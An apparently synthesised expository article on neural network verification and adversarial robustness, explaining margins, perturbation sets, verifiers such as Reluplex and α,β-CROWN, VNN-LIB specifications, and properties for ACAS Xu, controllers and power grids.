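# Neural network verification and adversarial robustness: shared problem, different guarantees

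## The two research fields and the question they share

Neural network verification and adversarial robustness are research fields that study what a neural network does when its input changes slightly. Researchers in adversarial robustness, a branch of machine learning, mostly search for small changes that make a network give a wrong answer, and train networks to withstand them. Verification researchers try to prove that no such change exists. Their field belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with proving that programs behave correctly. They also prove properties that don't involve an attacker, for example that a network steering a robot never turns it toward an obstacle.

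Both groups may report that the same network is robust on the same image, but adversarial robustness researchers base this on a search that found no adversarial example, while verification researchers base it on a proof.

### Classifiers, distances and attackers

A neural network computes one list of numbers from another, layer by layer. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. The most important activation function here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, x), so positive values pass unchanged and negative values become 0. If we know which ReLUs pass their input on and which return 0, the remaining computation is linear and easy to analyse. But n ReLUs allow up to 2^n such combinations, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness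 of Deep Neural Networks* that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

A classifier is a network that outputs a score for each class, such as each of the ten digits. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so the answer is correct when the margin is positive.

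Calling a change small requires a way to measure distance. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the distance used. Each image in MNIST, a standard benchmark of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8, while turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 on both measures.

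Verification research mostly uses L-infinity limits. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) lists 39 verification methods, of which 27 handle L-infinity and five handle L2. Meng, Bai and colleagues trace the preference to an early attack, the fast gradient sign method, whose strength is set by an L-infinity limit. The preference also has an algebraic reason. An L-infinity limit gives each pixel its own lowest and highest value, which a linear constraint solver accepts directly, whereas an L2 limit describes a ball with a curved surface.

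The perturbation set is the set of changed inputs being considered, often every point within a distance epsilon of a given input. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within those limits, so that the network gives a wrong answer. A network is locally robust at an input if the margin is positive everywhere in the perturbation set around it.

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights; in the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. An attack that fails without the weights might succeed with them, but a proof of robustness holds whatever the attacker knows, because it covers every point in the perturbation set. The verifier itself needs the weights, and Meng and colleagues assume throughout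 that it has them.

### Two beginnings

Verification came first and remained a small field for years. A 2003 survey, quoted in the 2016 blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, concluded that neural networks "do not fit into the current paradigms of software development and certification". In 2010, *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, by Pulina and Tacchella, presented one way to verify them. The method replaces a network with a simpler approximation made of linear constraints, built so that if the approximation is safe, the real network is too. A solver then checks the constraints. If it finds a violation that does not occur in the real network, the method refines the approximation and tries again.

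*Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) calls this the seminal contribution. But according to Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, the method could handle networks with at most 20 hidden nodes. Their own algorithm, also called Reluplex, handled networks with 300 ReLUs each, taken from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They aimed to certify software for flight, and most of the properties they checked concerned giving the aircraft correct advice and did not involve an adversary.

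Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered adversarial examples while studying what image classifiers learn. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they took an image and a wrong label and looked for the smallest change, in L2 distance, that would make the network give that label. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted combination of the size of the change and the network's error on the chosen label. For every image they tried, in every network they studied, this method produced an adversarial example that looked almost identical to the original.

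One of their digit classifiers had a test error of 1.64%. Changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Testing with random noise alone would have made the network look very robust. Some of the adversarial examples also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different images.

The same paper contains an early form of proof. Each layer can stretch a change in its input by at most some factor, and the product of these factors limits how far the output can move. Szegedy and colleagues observed that a small limit guarantees there are no adversarial examples, though a large one does not show that they exist. The factors they computed for the eight layers of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the period, multiply to about 790,000, far too large to guarantee anything useful. They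 proposed penalising the factors during training, mainly in the hope that networks would generalise better.

### How robustness became the verifiers' test property

A proof needs a specification that states exactly which inputs are allowed and what the outputs must satisfy. Aviation experts can write one for a collision-avoidance network because they know which way an aircraft should turn when an intruder approaches from the left. Nobody can write one for recognising cats because, as *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) explains, an image classifier should ideally match the labels a human would assign, and that is not a formal specification in the usual sense.

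Adversarial examples offered a way around the problem of specifying what a network should do. We can require that a picture labeled "cat" keep its label when every pixel changes slightly, without having to define a cat. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz and colleagues recommended robustness as a property to verify for this reason. Finding a specification is a main obstacle to verifying networks, but robustness is desirable for every network, so nobody has to write a new specification for each system.

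Huang and colleagues defined verification as an exhaustive search for adversarial examples. The user specifies a region around an image in which every picture should have the same class, and the kinds of change to consider, such as scratches or a different camera angle. Their tool, DLV, divides the region into finitely many points and works through them layer by layer, so that it finds a misclassification if there is one. They defended the division into points by noting that digital pixels take only whole values from 0 to 255. Katz and colleagues objected in *Reluplex* that when such a search finds no misclassification, the result holds only if the finite points faithfully represent the continuous region. Reluplex treats the region as continuous, so its results also cover the inputs between those points.

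The Reluplex paper also tested local robustness, alongside the aircraft-specific properties, at five inputs and five L-infinity distances. At the first input, Reluplex found adversarial examples at distances of 0.05 and above and proved that none existed at 0.025 and below. At the fifth, it proved robustness at all five distances, but the proof took 6 seconds at 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. A larger region leaves more ReLUs that can be either on or off, so there are more cases to examine.

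Other groups were also connecting verification with robustness. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), which presents another verifier, mentions earlier work on testing robustness against adversarial perturbations. The weak record of defences was another reason to pursue verification. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* cites Carlini and Wagner's 2017 finding that existing methods lacked thorough evaluation and often failed even to detect adversarial examples. It contrasts these methods with tools that could verify properties outright. In the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Albarghouthi calls robustness the most-studied correctness property of neural networks. He says this is because it is generic and because networks are notoriously fragile.

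### One number from two sides

Both fields try to find the lowest margin anywhere in the perturbation set around an input. If that margin is positive, the network is locally robust at that input. If it is zero or negative, the set contains a counterexample, which is an input whose output breaks the specification. For local robustness, a counterexample is an adversarial example.

An attack is an algorithm that searches for a counterexample. It runs the network at particular points, and the margin at any point it visits is at least as high as the lowest one, so an attack approaches the number from above. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a specification or to return a counterexample. Many verifiers compute a value that the margin cannot fall below, and so approach from below:

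proved lower bound ≤ lowest margin ≤ lowest margin the attack found

A toy network with one input x shows how an attack can fail to find an error while a verifier fails to prove that none exists. Suppose the correct class always has score 1 and the only other class has score ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The starting input is 0 and the perturbation set runs from −0.5 to 0.5. An attack that tries x = 0.3 finds a margin of 0.7. A simple verifier bounds each ReLU separately, at 0.5, so the wrong class scores at most 1 and the margin is at least 0, but a proof needs a positive margin. The two ReLUs can never both be positive, so the true lowest margin is 0.5. The verifier can prove this by treating positive and negative x as separate cases, since one ReLU is 0 in each. Checking two cases takes almost no computation, but the number of cases can become unmanageable with 300 ReLUs.

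Some verifiers do not compute the bound. Reluplex, for instance, searches directly for a point where another class scores highest, and either finds one or shows that none exists.

### What each result entitles one to say

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. The simple verifier in the toy example is sound but incomplete, and splitting into cases makes it complete.

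| Result | What one may say | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Proved, by a sound verifier | No input in the perturbation set makes the network fail | Inputs outside the set, and other images |
| Counterexample found, by a verifier or an attack | The network is not robust at this input; running it on the counterexample confirms this | How common such failures are |
| Unknown | The verifier reached no decision | Whether a counterexample exists |
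| Attack failed | This attack, with this much effort, found nothing | Whether a counterexample exists |

The first row describes a certificate, a result guaranteeing that no counterexample exists in a stated set. (Some certificates carry a stated probability of error.) The last two rows both leave open whether a counterexample exists, although a failed attack often sounds more reassuring than "unknown". A failed attack does give some information, since a strong attack would probably have found an easy counterexample, but the amount depends on the attack.

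Verification papers often write "proved" as UNSAT (unsatisfiable) and "counterexample found" as SAT, which is easy to misread. The solver checks whether any input satisfies a description of a violation, so UNSAT means that no violation exists.

Meng and colleagues call a verifier "complete" if it raises no false alarms, even if it may miss violations. By that definition, even an attack is complete, because every counterexample it returns is real. They add that soundness, completeness and a reasonable running time are hard to achieve together. Early verifiers had long running times, which was tolerable while networks were small. Later ones have more often sacrificed completeness, and return "unknown" where the older tools would have kept computing.

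### What the citation maps show

Citation data show roughly how close the fields are and how they compare in size. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) groups research papers into clusters based on the citations between them. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) identifies three clusters with a substantial amount of robustness research. The largest, with 4,406 papers, is almost exclusively about creating adversarial examples and defending against them. The second, with 967 papers, mixes adversarial examples with attacks on training data and other security work. The third has 781 papers on testing and verifying machine-learning systems, "plus some work on adversarial examples".

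This fits two communities that read each other's work, one more than five times the size of the other, but the brief does not directly measure the gap between verification and adversarial robustness. The brief's third cluster combines proof with ordinary testing. The search terms included "adversarial example" but not "verification", so the search may have missed clusters of verification papers. The map behind the brief also dates from before August 2021, and the brief gives no count of citations between clusters.

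Reference lists show some contact between the two fields. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report on the annual competition for verifiers, cites the paper by Szegedy and colleagues and *Towards deep learning models resistant to adversarial attacks*, a standard work on training robust networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) also cites the latter.

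Broader counts of AI safety research do not give a separate figure for each field. *The state of global AI safety research*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, estimates that about 30,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2017 and 2022, about 2% of all AI research, but gives no figure for verification or adversarial robustness. A 2026 count covers the 55,794 papers accepted between 2019 and mid-2026 by three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model sorted them by title and abstract, placing 2,328 under AI safety and 298 of those under adversarial robustness. None of its 17 categories is verification, and much verification research appears at venues the count leaves out, such as the conference on Computer Aided Verification, where Pulina and Tacchella's paper and *Reluplex* were both published.

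## Writing down robustness so that it can be checked

Attacking or verifying a network requires a written specification. Researchers who build attacks usually write robustness as an optimisation problem, where the aim is to find the lowest margin, while verification researchers often write it as a satisfiability problem, where the aim is to decide whether any input meets a list of conditions. For local robustness the two forms are equivalent, so an attack and a verifier can work on the same property.

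### Two forms of one property

Let x₀ be an input whose correct class is c, and let B be the perturbation set around it. Write f_c(x) for the score of the correct class at x, and f_j(x) for the score of another class j. The margin is

m(x) = f_c(x) − (the largest f_j(x) with j ≠ c)

and local robustness has these two forms:

- **Optimisation:** the minimum of m(x) over all x in B is greater than 0.
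- **Satisfiability:** no x in B and no class j ≠ c satisfy f_j(x) ≥ f_c(x).

If some x and j satisfy the inequality, then m(x) ≤ 0, so the minimum cannot be positive. If no such pair exists, the margin is positive at every point of B, including the point where it reaches its minimum, so the minimum is positive. This last step requires a minimum to exist, which it does for a ReLU network when B is bounded and includes its boundary. Without the boundary, the margin could approach 0 without reaching it. A tie counts as a failure in both forms.

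*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives one definition that covers both fields. An adversarial input must be admissible (for example, with each pixel between 0 and 1), lie within a distance α of the original, and change the network's behaviour by at least β. With α and β fixed, whether such an input exists is a yes-or-no question. Minimising α gives the search that Szegedy and colleagues ran for the smallest harmful change. Maximising β gives the attack used in adversarial training, which looks for the input with the highest loss, a measure of how badly the output fits the correct label.

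Local robustness depends only on the sign of the margin, and the point with the highest loss may not be the point with the lowest margin. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If p is above 0.5, the network's answer is right, but if p is 0.3 and there are ten classes, the answer may be right or wrong, depending on how the other 0.7 is spread.

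### From a property to a file

Verifiers in the annual competition, VNN-COMP, read the trained network from a file in ONNX, a common exchange format for machine-learning models, and the specification from a second file in a language called VNN-LIB.

A typical property has the form "for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))", where P describes the allowed inputs and Q the acceptable outputs. VNN-LIB cannot express "for every". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) explains that the writer must instead negate the property by hand and ask whether there is an x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. The file therefore describes a counterexample, so "unsat" means that none exists and the property is proved.

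The negation of "the correct class scores higher than every other class" is "at least one other class scores as high". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* therefore prescribes a disjunction, a list of alternatives joined by "or", for robustness benchmarks. With ten classes, there are nine alternatives. Joining them with "and" would instead describe an input for which all nine wrong classes score at least as high as the correct one. "Unsat" would then prove only that no such input exists, which is much weaker than robustness.

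Forgetting to negate is a worse mistake, and the documentation has not always helped users avoid it. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) presents the output constraints as the safe zone, the opposite of the competition's convention. Its example restricts a cruise-control network's suggested acceleration to between −3 and 1. Under the competition's rules, "sat" for that constraint would mean only that some input leads to a permitted acceleration, and "unsat" that every input leads to a forbidden one. The formula also disagrees with the sentence explaining it, which gives the range as −1 to 3, and a verifier could not detect the discrepancy.

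### A worked example

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to follow by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
margin = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂

We can read this as a classifier whose correct class always scores 2.5 and whose only other class scores h₁ + h₂. The central input is (0, 0), where both ReLUs return 0 and the margin is 2.5. With an L-infinity limit of epsilon, the perturbation set is the square in which x₁ and x₂ each range from −epsilon to epsilon. The network is locally robust at (0, 0) if the minimum margin over that square is positive, which means that h₁ + h₂ is below 2.5 at every point in the square.

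A VNN-LIB file needs a number in place of epsilon. For epsilon = 1, the query in version 2.0 of the language looks like this, after an opening line that gives the version:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,2]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0]  1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1]  1.0))

(assert (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,0]))
```

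Indices start at zero, so X[0,0] is x₁ and X[0,1] is x₂. Y[0,0] is the score of the correct class, and Y[0,1] is the score of the other class. The four middle lines describe the square, and the last line describes the violation. All five assertions must hold together. The weights and ReLUs are in the ONNX file instead. Because the variables are declared "real", the verifier may treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although a computer rounds its results.

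### Other meanings of "robust"

Keeping the correct class is only one definition of robustness. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes four definitions and pairs each with a training method.

| Definition | Condition on every x within epsilon of x₀ | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The correct class has the highest score | Data augmentation: add altered copies of the training images, with the same labels |
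| Strong classification robustness | The probability of the correct class is above η | Logical constraints: add a penalty whenever the output breaks a given formula |
| Standard robustness | The output differs from the output at x₀ by at most δ | Adversarial training: train on the worst inputs an attack finds; or logical constraints |
| Lipschitz robustness | The output differs from the output at x₀ by at most L times the distance from x to x₀ | Limits on how far the network can stretch a change; or logical constraints |

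Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = Lε, because no allowed input is further than ε from x₀. The converse fails, because standard robustness allows the output to change by the full δ very close to x₀. A ReLU network satisfies the Lipschitz condition for some L because it consists of finitely many linear pieces, but that L can be far larger than δ/ε.

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness when η is at least 0.5, because a class with more than half the probability must be the most probable. With η = 0.4 the implication does not hold, because the correct class could have probability 0.41 while another has 0.45. Casadio and colleagues recommend setting η above 0.5 and use 0.52.

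Classification robustness and standard robustness do not imply each other. Casadio and colleagues imagine a blurry digit that the network labels 7 with probability 51%. A small change that raises this to 91% keeps the class the same but moves the output a long way. If the change instead lowers it to 49%, the output hardly moves, but the label may flip to 9. However, if no score can change by more than δ, a correct answer stays correct when its score exceeds every other score by more than 2δ. The stretch factors that Szegedy and colleagues multiplied together support a proof of this kind.

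Pairing adversarial training with standard robustness is open to question. Adversarial training reduces the worst-case loss against the correct label. With the usual loss, this means raising the lowest probability the network assigns to the correct class. Keeping the loss below −log 0.52, or about 0.65, everywhere in the perturbation set is the same as strong classification robustness with η = 0.52. Standard robustness instead compares the output with the network's own output at x₀, even if that output is wrong.

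Verification results can change completely with the definition of robustness. Casadio and colleagues trained small networks with 30 hidden neurons on pictures of clothing and of traffic signs, and ran the verifier Marabou on 200 test images with ε = 0.1. The clothing network trained for Lipschitz robustness satisfied standard robustness on 100% of images, classification robustness on 34% and Lipschitz robustness on none. For traffic signs the figures were 97%, 4.5% and zero. Part of the spread comes from the parameters, because they tested standard robustness with δ = 10, while Lipschitz robustness with L = 10 implies the much stricter δ = 1. They also consider Lipschitz robustness not yet feasible for solvers such as Marabou, so the zeros may partly reflect the solver's limits.

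Casadio and colleagues advise against both class-based definitions because they can contradict themselves near a true boundary between classes. If two images with different correct classes lie within 2 × epsilon of each other, their perturbation sets overlap, and no network can give a shared point both labels. Katz and colleagues had a similar worry in 2017 and proposed limiting the change in each class's score instead. They tried this on one of the collision-avoidance networks with an input distance of 0.018. At one input, Reluplex found a change in score of at least 0.02 and proved that none reached 0.03, which took 10.6 hours on a single machine. The competition's benchmarks still define robustness by the class, which is what most users of a classifier care about.

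### Local and global robustness

Local robustness covers only one perturbation set at a time. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) explains why a classifier that gives more than one answer cannot keep the same class around every possible input. Such a classifier has a boundary between its classes, and a tiny change to an input right beside that boundary can change the predicted class.

Definitions of global robustness avoid this in different ways. Katz and colleagues require that no class's score differ by more than a set amount between any two inputs within a given distance of each other. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* adds a "cannot certify" label and requires that nearby inputs never receive different ordinary labels. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) allows nearby inputs to receive different classes as long as the network has low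 confidence in both.

The global robustness property in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) covers every input, even meaningless noise. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that there is no reason to specify how a network should behave on inputs it will never receive in operation. But nobody has a precise description of the inputs it will receive, so specifications usually approximate them with small regions around the training examples, which leads back to local robustness.

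Global robustness is also much harder to prove than local robustness. A counterexample is a pair of inputs rather than a single one, so the verifier has to analyze two copies of the network at once. The inputs also range over a larger region, which slows the proof just as a larger epsilon does for local robustness. In 2017 Reluplex could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. The gap has since widened. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), which presents a faster method, reports that local tools handle thousands of neurons, while earlier verifiers for global robustness handle tens at most.

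### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could describe only one network, with one input and one output. Comparing two runs required merging two copies of the network into one larger ONNX file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the merged file is not the network people deploy, and that a verifier cannot reuse results about one copy when analysing the other. Version 1.0 also had no way to refer to hidden neurons or to state which type of number the network uses. It lacked a formal grammar, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. It also lacked a formal semantics, which is a mathematical definition of the problem each file describes.

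The developers asked for comments on a new version through the mailing list *vnn-list* in July 2025, and Daggitt (2025) announced the result in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* that December. It supports several networks in one query, networks with several inputs and outputs, and constraints on hidden layers. For a global property of the example network, we could add a second copy:

```
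(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  U real [1,2])
  (declare-output V real [1,2]))
```

Further assertions would require X and U to be close together and Y and V to be far apart. The "equal-to" line specifies that both declarations refer to the same ONNX file, so the verifier can share bounds between them. "isomorphic-to" covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Properties such as monotonicity also need two copies of the network. Version 2.0 also supports nonlinear arithmetic, so a single assertion about a sum of squares can express an L2 limit, if the verifier can handle it.

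VNN-LIB's formal semantics has a gap that its developers cannot close alone, because ONNX has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX's documentation explains convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence. To deal with this, Roy and colleagues list what any network format must define, then define VNN-LIB in terms of that list. They checked the standard's consistency in Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs. A query's meaning is still only as precise as that of the network file that comes with it.

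Every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 was available in the new format. The verifiers could read most of the new files and used version 1.0 for the rest. The organisers plan to move fully to version 2.0 in 2027.

Writers still have to negate properties by hand and set bounds on each pixel separately, which takes 1,568 comparisons for one MNIST image. Two higher-level languages, Vehicle and CAISAR, remove much of this work. Both let users write "for all" directly and apply one property to a whole dataset.

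### When the specification is wrong

A correct proof can certify a mistake if the specification is badly chosen. The simplest case is a central input, x₀, that the network already misclassifies. Katz and colleagues define local robustness as keeping the label that the network gives to x₀, so a network that labels every image "3" satisfies the definition at every image and every distance. If the specification uses the correct class instead, as the margin does, a misclassified x₀ is itself a counterexample. Casadio and colleagues still prefer to compare with the network's own output where they can, to measure robustness separately from accuracy. That is reasonable as long as nobody reads the result as a guarantee of correct answers.

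A subtler fault arises when the perturbation set includes inputs that belong to another class. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses the term "invariance-based adversarial examples" for inputs whose true class has changed while the network's answer has stayed the same. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) used such examples against an MNIST classifier certified on 87% of test images at an L-infinity distance of 0.4. For each of 100 test digits, their algorithm found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and moved the original toward it within that distance limit. They also made some examples by hand. An example counted as successful if at least 70% of human labellers agreed on a new digit.

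At distance 0.4, the algorithm succeeded on 37% of the digits and the handmade changes on 88%. The classifier agreed with the human labellers on 60% of the algorithm's images and 12% of the handmade ones. The classifier's certificates were valid, but many guaranteed the wrong answer. At distance 0.3, the success rates were 21% and 26%. The limit of 0.4 is very large for MNIST, since at 0.5 an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey.

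A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. A perfect measure would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, so anyone who had it could classify any image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

The same kind of fault can produce false alarms. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues studied counterexamples whose new label a human might accept, such as a sloppy 0 that also looks like a 6. Starting from 1,000 images in each dataset, they ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on three networks for MNIST, at distances of 0.03 and 0.05, and three for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at 0.03. In place of human experts, they used a panel of other classifiers, nine for MNIST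 and 13 for CIFAR-10. They counted a counterexample as a false positive if about 30% of the panel agreed with the network's new label.

Afzal and colleagues report false-positive rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but these figures match only one network at one distance in each dataset. Their full counts give 190 of 3,320 counterexamples for MNIST, or 5.7%, and 75 of 2,231 for CIFAR-10, or 3.4%. They also checked the panel's verdicts by hand for one network per dataset. For MNIST, 13 of the 48 counterexamples the panel classed as false positives were genuine errors, and 44 of the 647 it classed as errors were false positives. The corrected total is 79 false positives out of 695, or 11.4%, although the paper gives 12.86%, and the panel had missed more than half of them.

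They then changed the specification to let the network give any label the panel accepted for the original image. On the same MNIST network, the share of false positives fell to 3.2%, and the number of images with a proof rose from 294 to 307 out of 993. The new specification is weaker on ambiguous images, because if the panel accepts both 4 and 9, a proof no longer rules out a switch between them.

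## Writing down properties that involve no attacker

A local robustness specification covers a small region around one data point. For a network that steers an aircraft or balances a drone, engineers can often specify a larger region, because the network has only a few inputs and they are physical quantities such as distance and speed. Engineers can take the allowed inputs from physics or from a requirements document, so the region may be very large and need not lie near any test example. A counterexample matters even without an attacker, because the aircraft may reach that input in ordinary flight.

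### Turn advice for aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues verified its prototype networks in 2017. An earlier design stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. The prototype replaces the table with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one of five previous advisories paired with one of nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

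Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The option with the lowest score is chosen, whereas classifiers usually choose the highest.

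Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out a fault between the tested points. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten properties, including these five (speeds are in feet per second and angles in radians):

| Property | Allowed inputs | Required output | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distance at least 55,947.691 feet, own speed at least 1,145, intruder's speed at most 60 | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | Proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
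| 2 | As in property 1 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the highest score | Proved on 1 network, violated on 35 |
| 3 | Distance 1,500 to 1,800 feet, angle −0.06 to 0.06, heading at least 3.10, own speed at least 980, intruder's speed at least 960 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | Proved on 42 networks |
| 7 | Any distance up to 60,760 feet, any angle or heading, own speed 100 to 1,200, intruder's speed 0 to 1,200 | Neither strong turn has the lowest score | Timed out on 1 network |
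| 8 | Distance as in property 7, angle −π to −0.75π, heading −0.1 to 0.1, both speeds 600 to 1,200 | "Clear of conflict" or weak left has the lowest score | Violated on 1 network |

Property 3 describes a head-on encounter in which the two aircraft would cover the remaining distance in under a second. A violation is an input where "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the other four options. All four comparisons must hold at once, so the query joins them with "and", whereas a robustness query joins its alternatives with "or".

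Property 7 covers the entire operating range that the software company MathWorks lists for the network, so a proof would leave no situation in that range unchecked. Regions this large are manageable partly because the network has only five inputs. Halving every input range gives 32 smaller boxes for this network, but 2^784 for an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels.

Expert specifications can still be wrong. Katz and colleagues later judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8, however, was a real fault. The network disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had also shown, and its developers planned to retrain it.

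Reluplex took about four and a half days of computing time to complete its 41 proofs of property 1. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, and Vibecheck, now decide all 186 ACAS Xu instances, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Each verifier proved 139 instances and found counterexamples for 47. The competition still uses property 2, so at least 35 of those 47 are violations that Katz and colleagues considered acceptable.

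### Stability and safety of a controller

A neural controller reads the state of a machine, such as its position and velocity, and chooses an action. Let F(x) be the state one step after x, when the controller has acted. To prove that the machine settles at a target state, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and satisfies

V(F(x)) < V(x) for every x other than the target with V(x) < c.

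V works like height in a bowl whose rim is at height c. If V falls at every step, the machine cannot leave the bowl. The machine also settles at the bottom, provided that V and F are continuous and the region is bounded.

The competition's Lyapunov benchmark concerns a simplified drone that moves in two dimensions. Each of its 80 instances covers a ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, and Vibecheck both proved 68 instances and found counterexamples for the other 12. PyRAT and NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, found some of the counterexamples but proved no instances. The benchmark approximates the drone's motion with another small ReLU network, so a proof does not show how far the real drone departs from that approximation.

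A machine can also be safe without settling anywhere. Suppose a network h marks the states it considers safe by giving them a value of at most 0. Two conditions are then enough:

- **Constraint satisfaction:** if h(x) ≤ 0, then x meets the safety requirement, for example that a robot is not touching a wall.
- **Forward invariance:** if h(x) ≤ 0, then h(F(x)) ≤ 0.

A machine that starts in a marked state always moves to another marked state, so checking a single step covers any number of steps. The benchmark *cersyve* tests both conditions over an entire bounded state space with two to six dimensions. Three verifiers decided all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

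### Databases and power grids

Networks also replace ordinary algorithms inside computer systems. A learned index, for example, predicts where a database has stored a record. Its specification is an error bound: for every key between a and b, the predicted position must lie between p and q. Other networks estimate how many records a query will return, or choose the quality of a video stream. Some of their specifications require monotonicity:

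if x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

A query that covers a wider range, for instance, should never get a lower estimate.

α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances of this benchmark, which its developers had also helped to create. However, a real learned index often consists of a tree of small networks, in which one network's prediction determines which network runs next. Verifiers handle that switch poorly, so the benchmark's developers trained one larger network to replace the tree. Their proofs apply to the replacement.

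In power grids, operators solve an optimisation problem called AC optimal power flow to decide how much each generator should produce. A network can predict the solution from the demand at each point in the grid, but the prediction may break physical or engineering limits. The specification sets a tolerance for each type of violation:

violation(d, f(d)) ≤ tolerance, for every demand d in a box around a known demand d₀.

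The benchmark has four types of property. The power entering and leaving each node must balance, and line flows, generator output and voltage must each stay within limits. The formulas for some violations contain sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB cannot express, so the developers built those formulas into the network. α,β-CROWN decided 68 of the 69 instances, 62 of them by proving the property.

This benchmark has no attacker, but it looks much like a robustness problem. The region is a box around one known point, and the networks have up to 402 inputs. The developers also used a standard attack, projected gradient descent, to choose box sizes and tolerances for which counterexamples are not easy to find. They acknowledge that the changes in demand do not exactly match physical laws.

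### Errors that grow in a closed loop

A controller's action changes the state it reads next, which engineers call a closed loop. If they have no function such as V or h, they can follow the machine step by step. The verifier starts with a set of possible initial states and computes a set that contains every state the machine could reach after one control period. It then repeats the calculation from the new set.

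Small errors can grow quickly. Suppose the state x starts between −1 and 1, the controller outputs u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u. The true range halves at every step, and after ten steps it is about ±0.001. A simple verifier tracks the ranges of x and u separately, ignoring that u depends on x. It adds −0.5 to 0.5 to the range of x and computes a next state between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps its range is about ±58. The verifier is sound, because the true states are inside that range, but the range is too wide to be useful.

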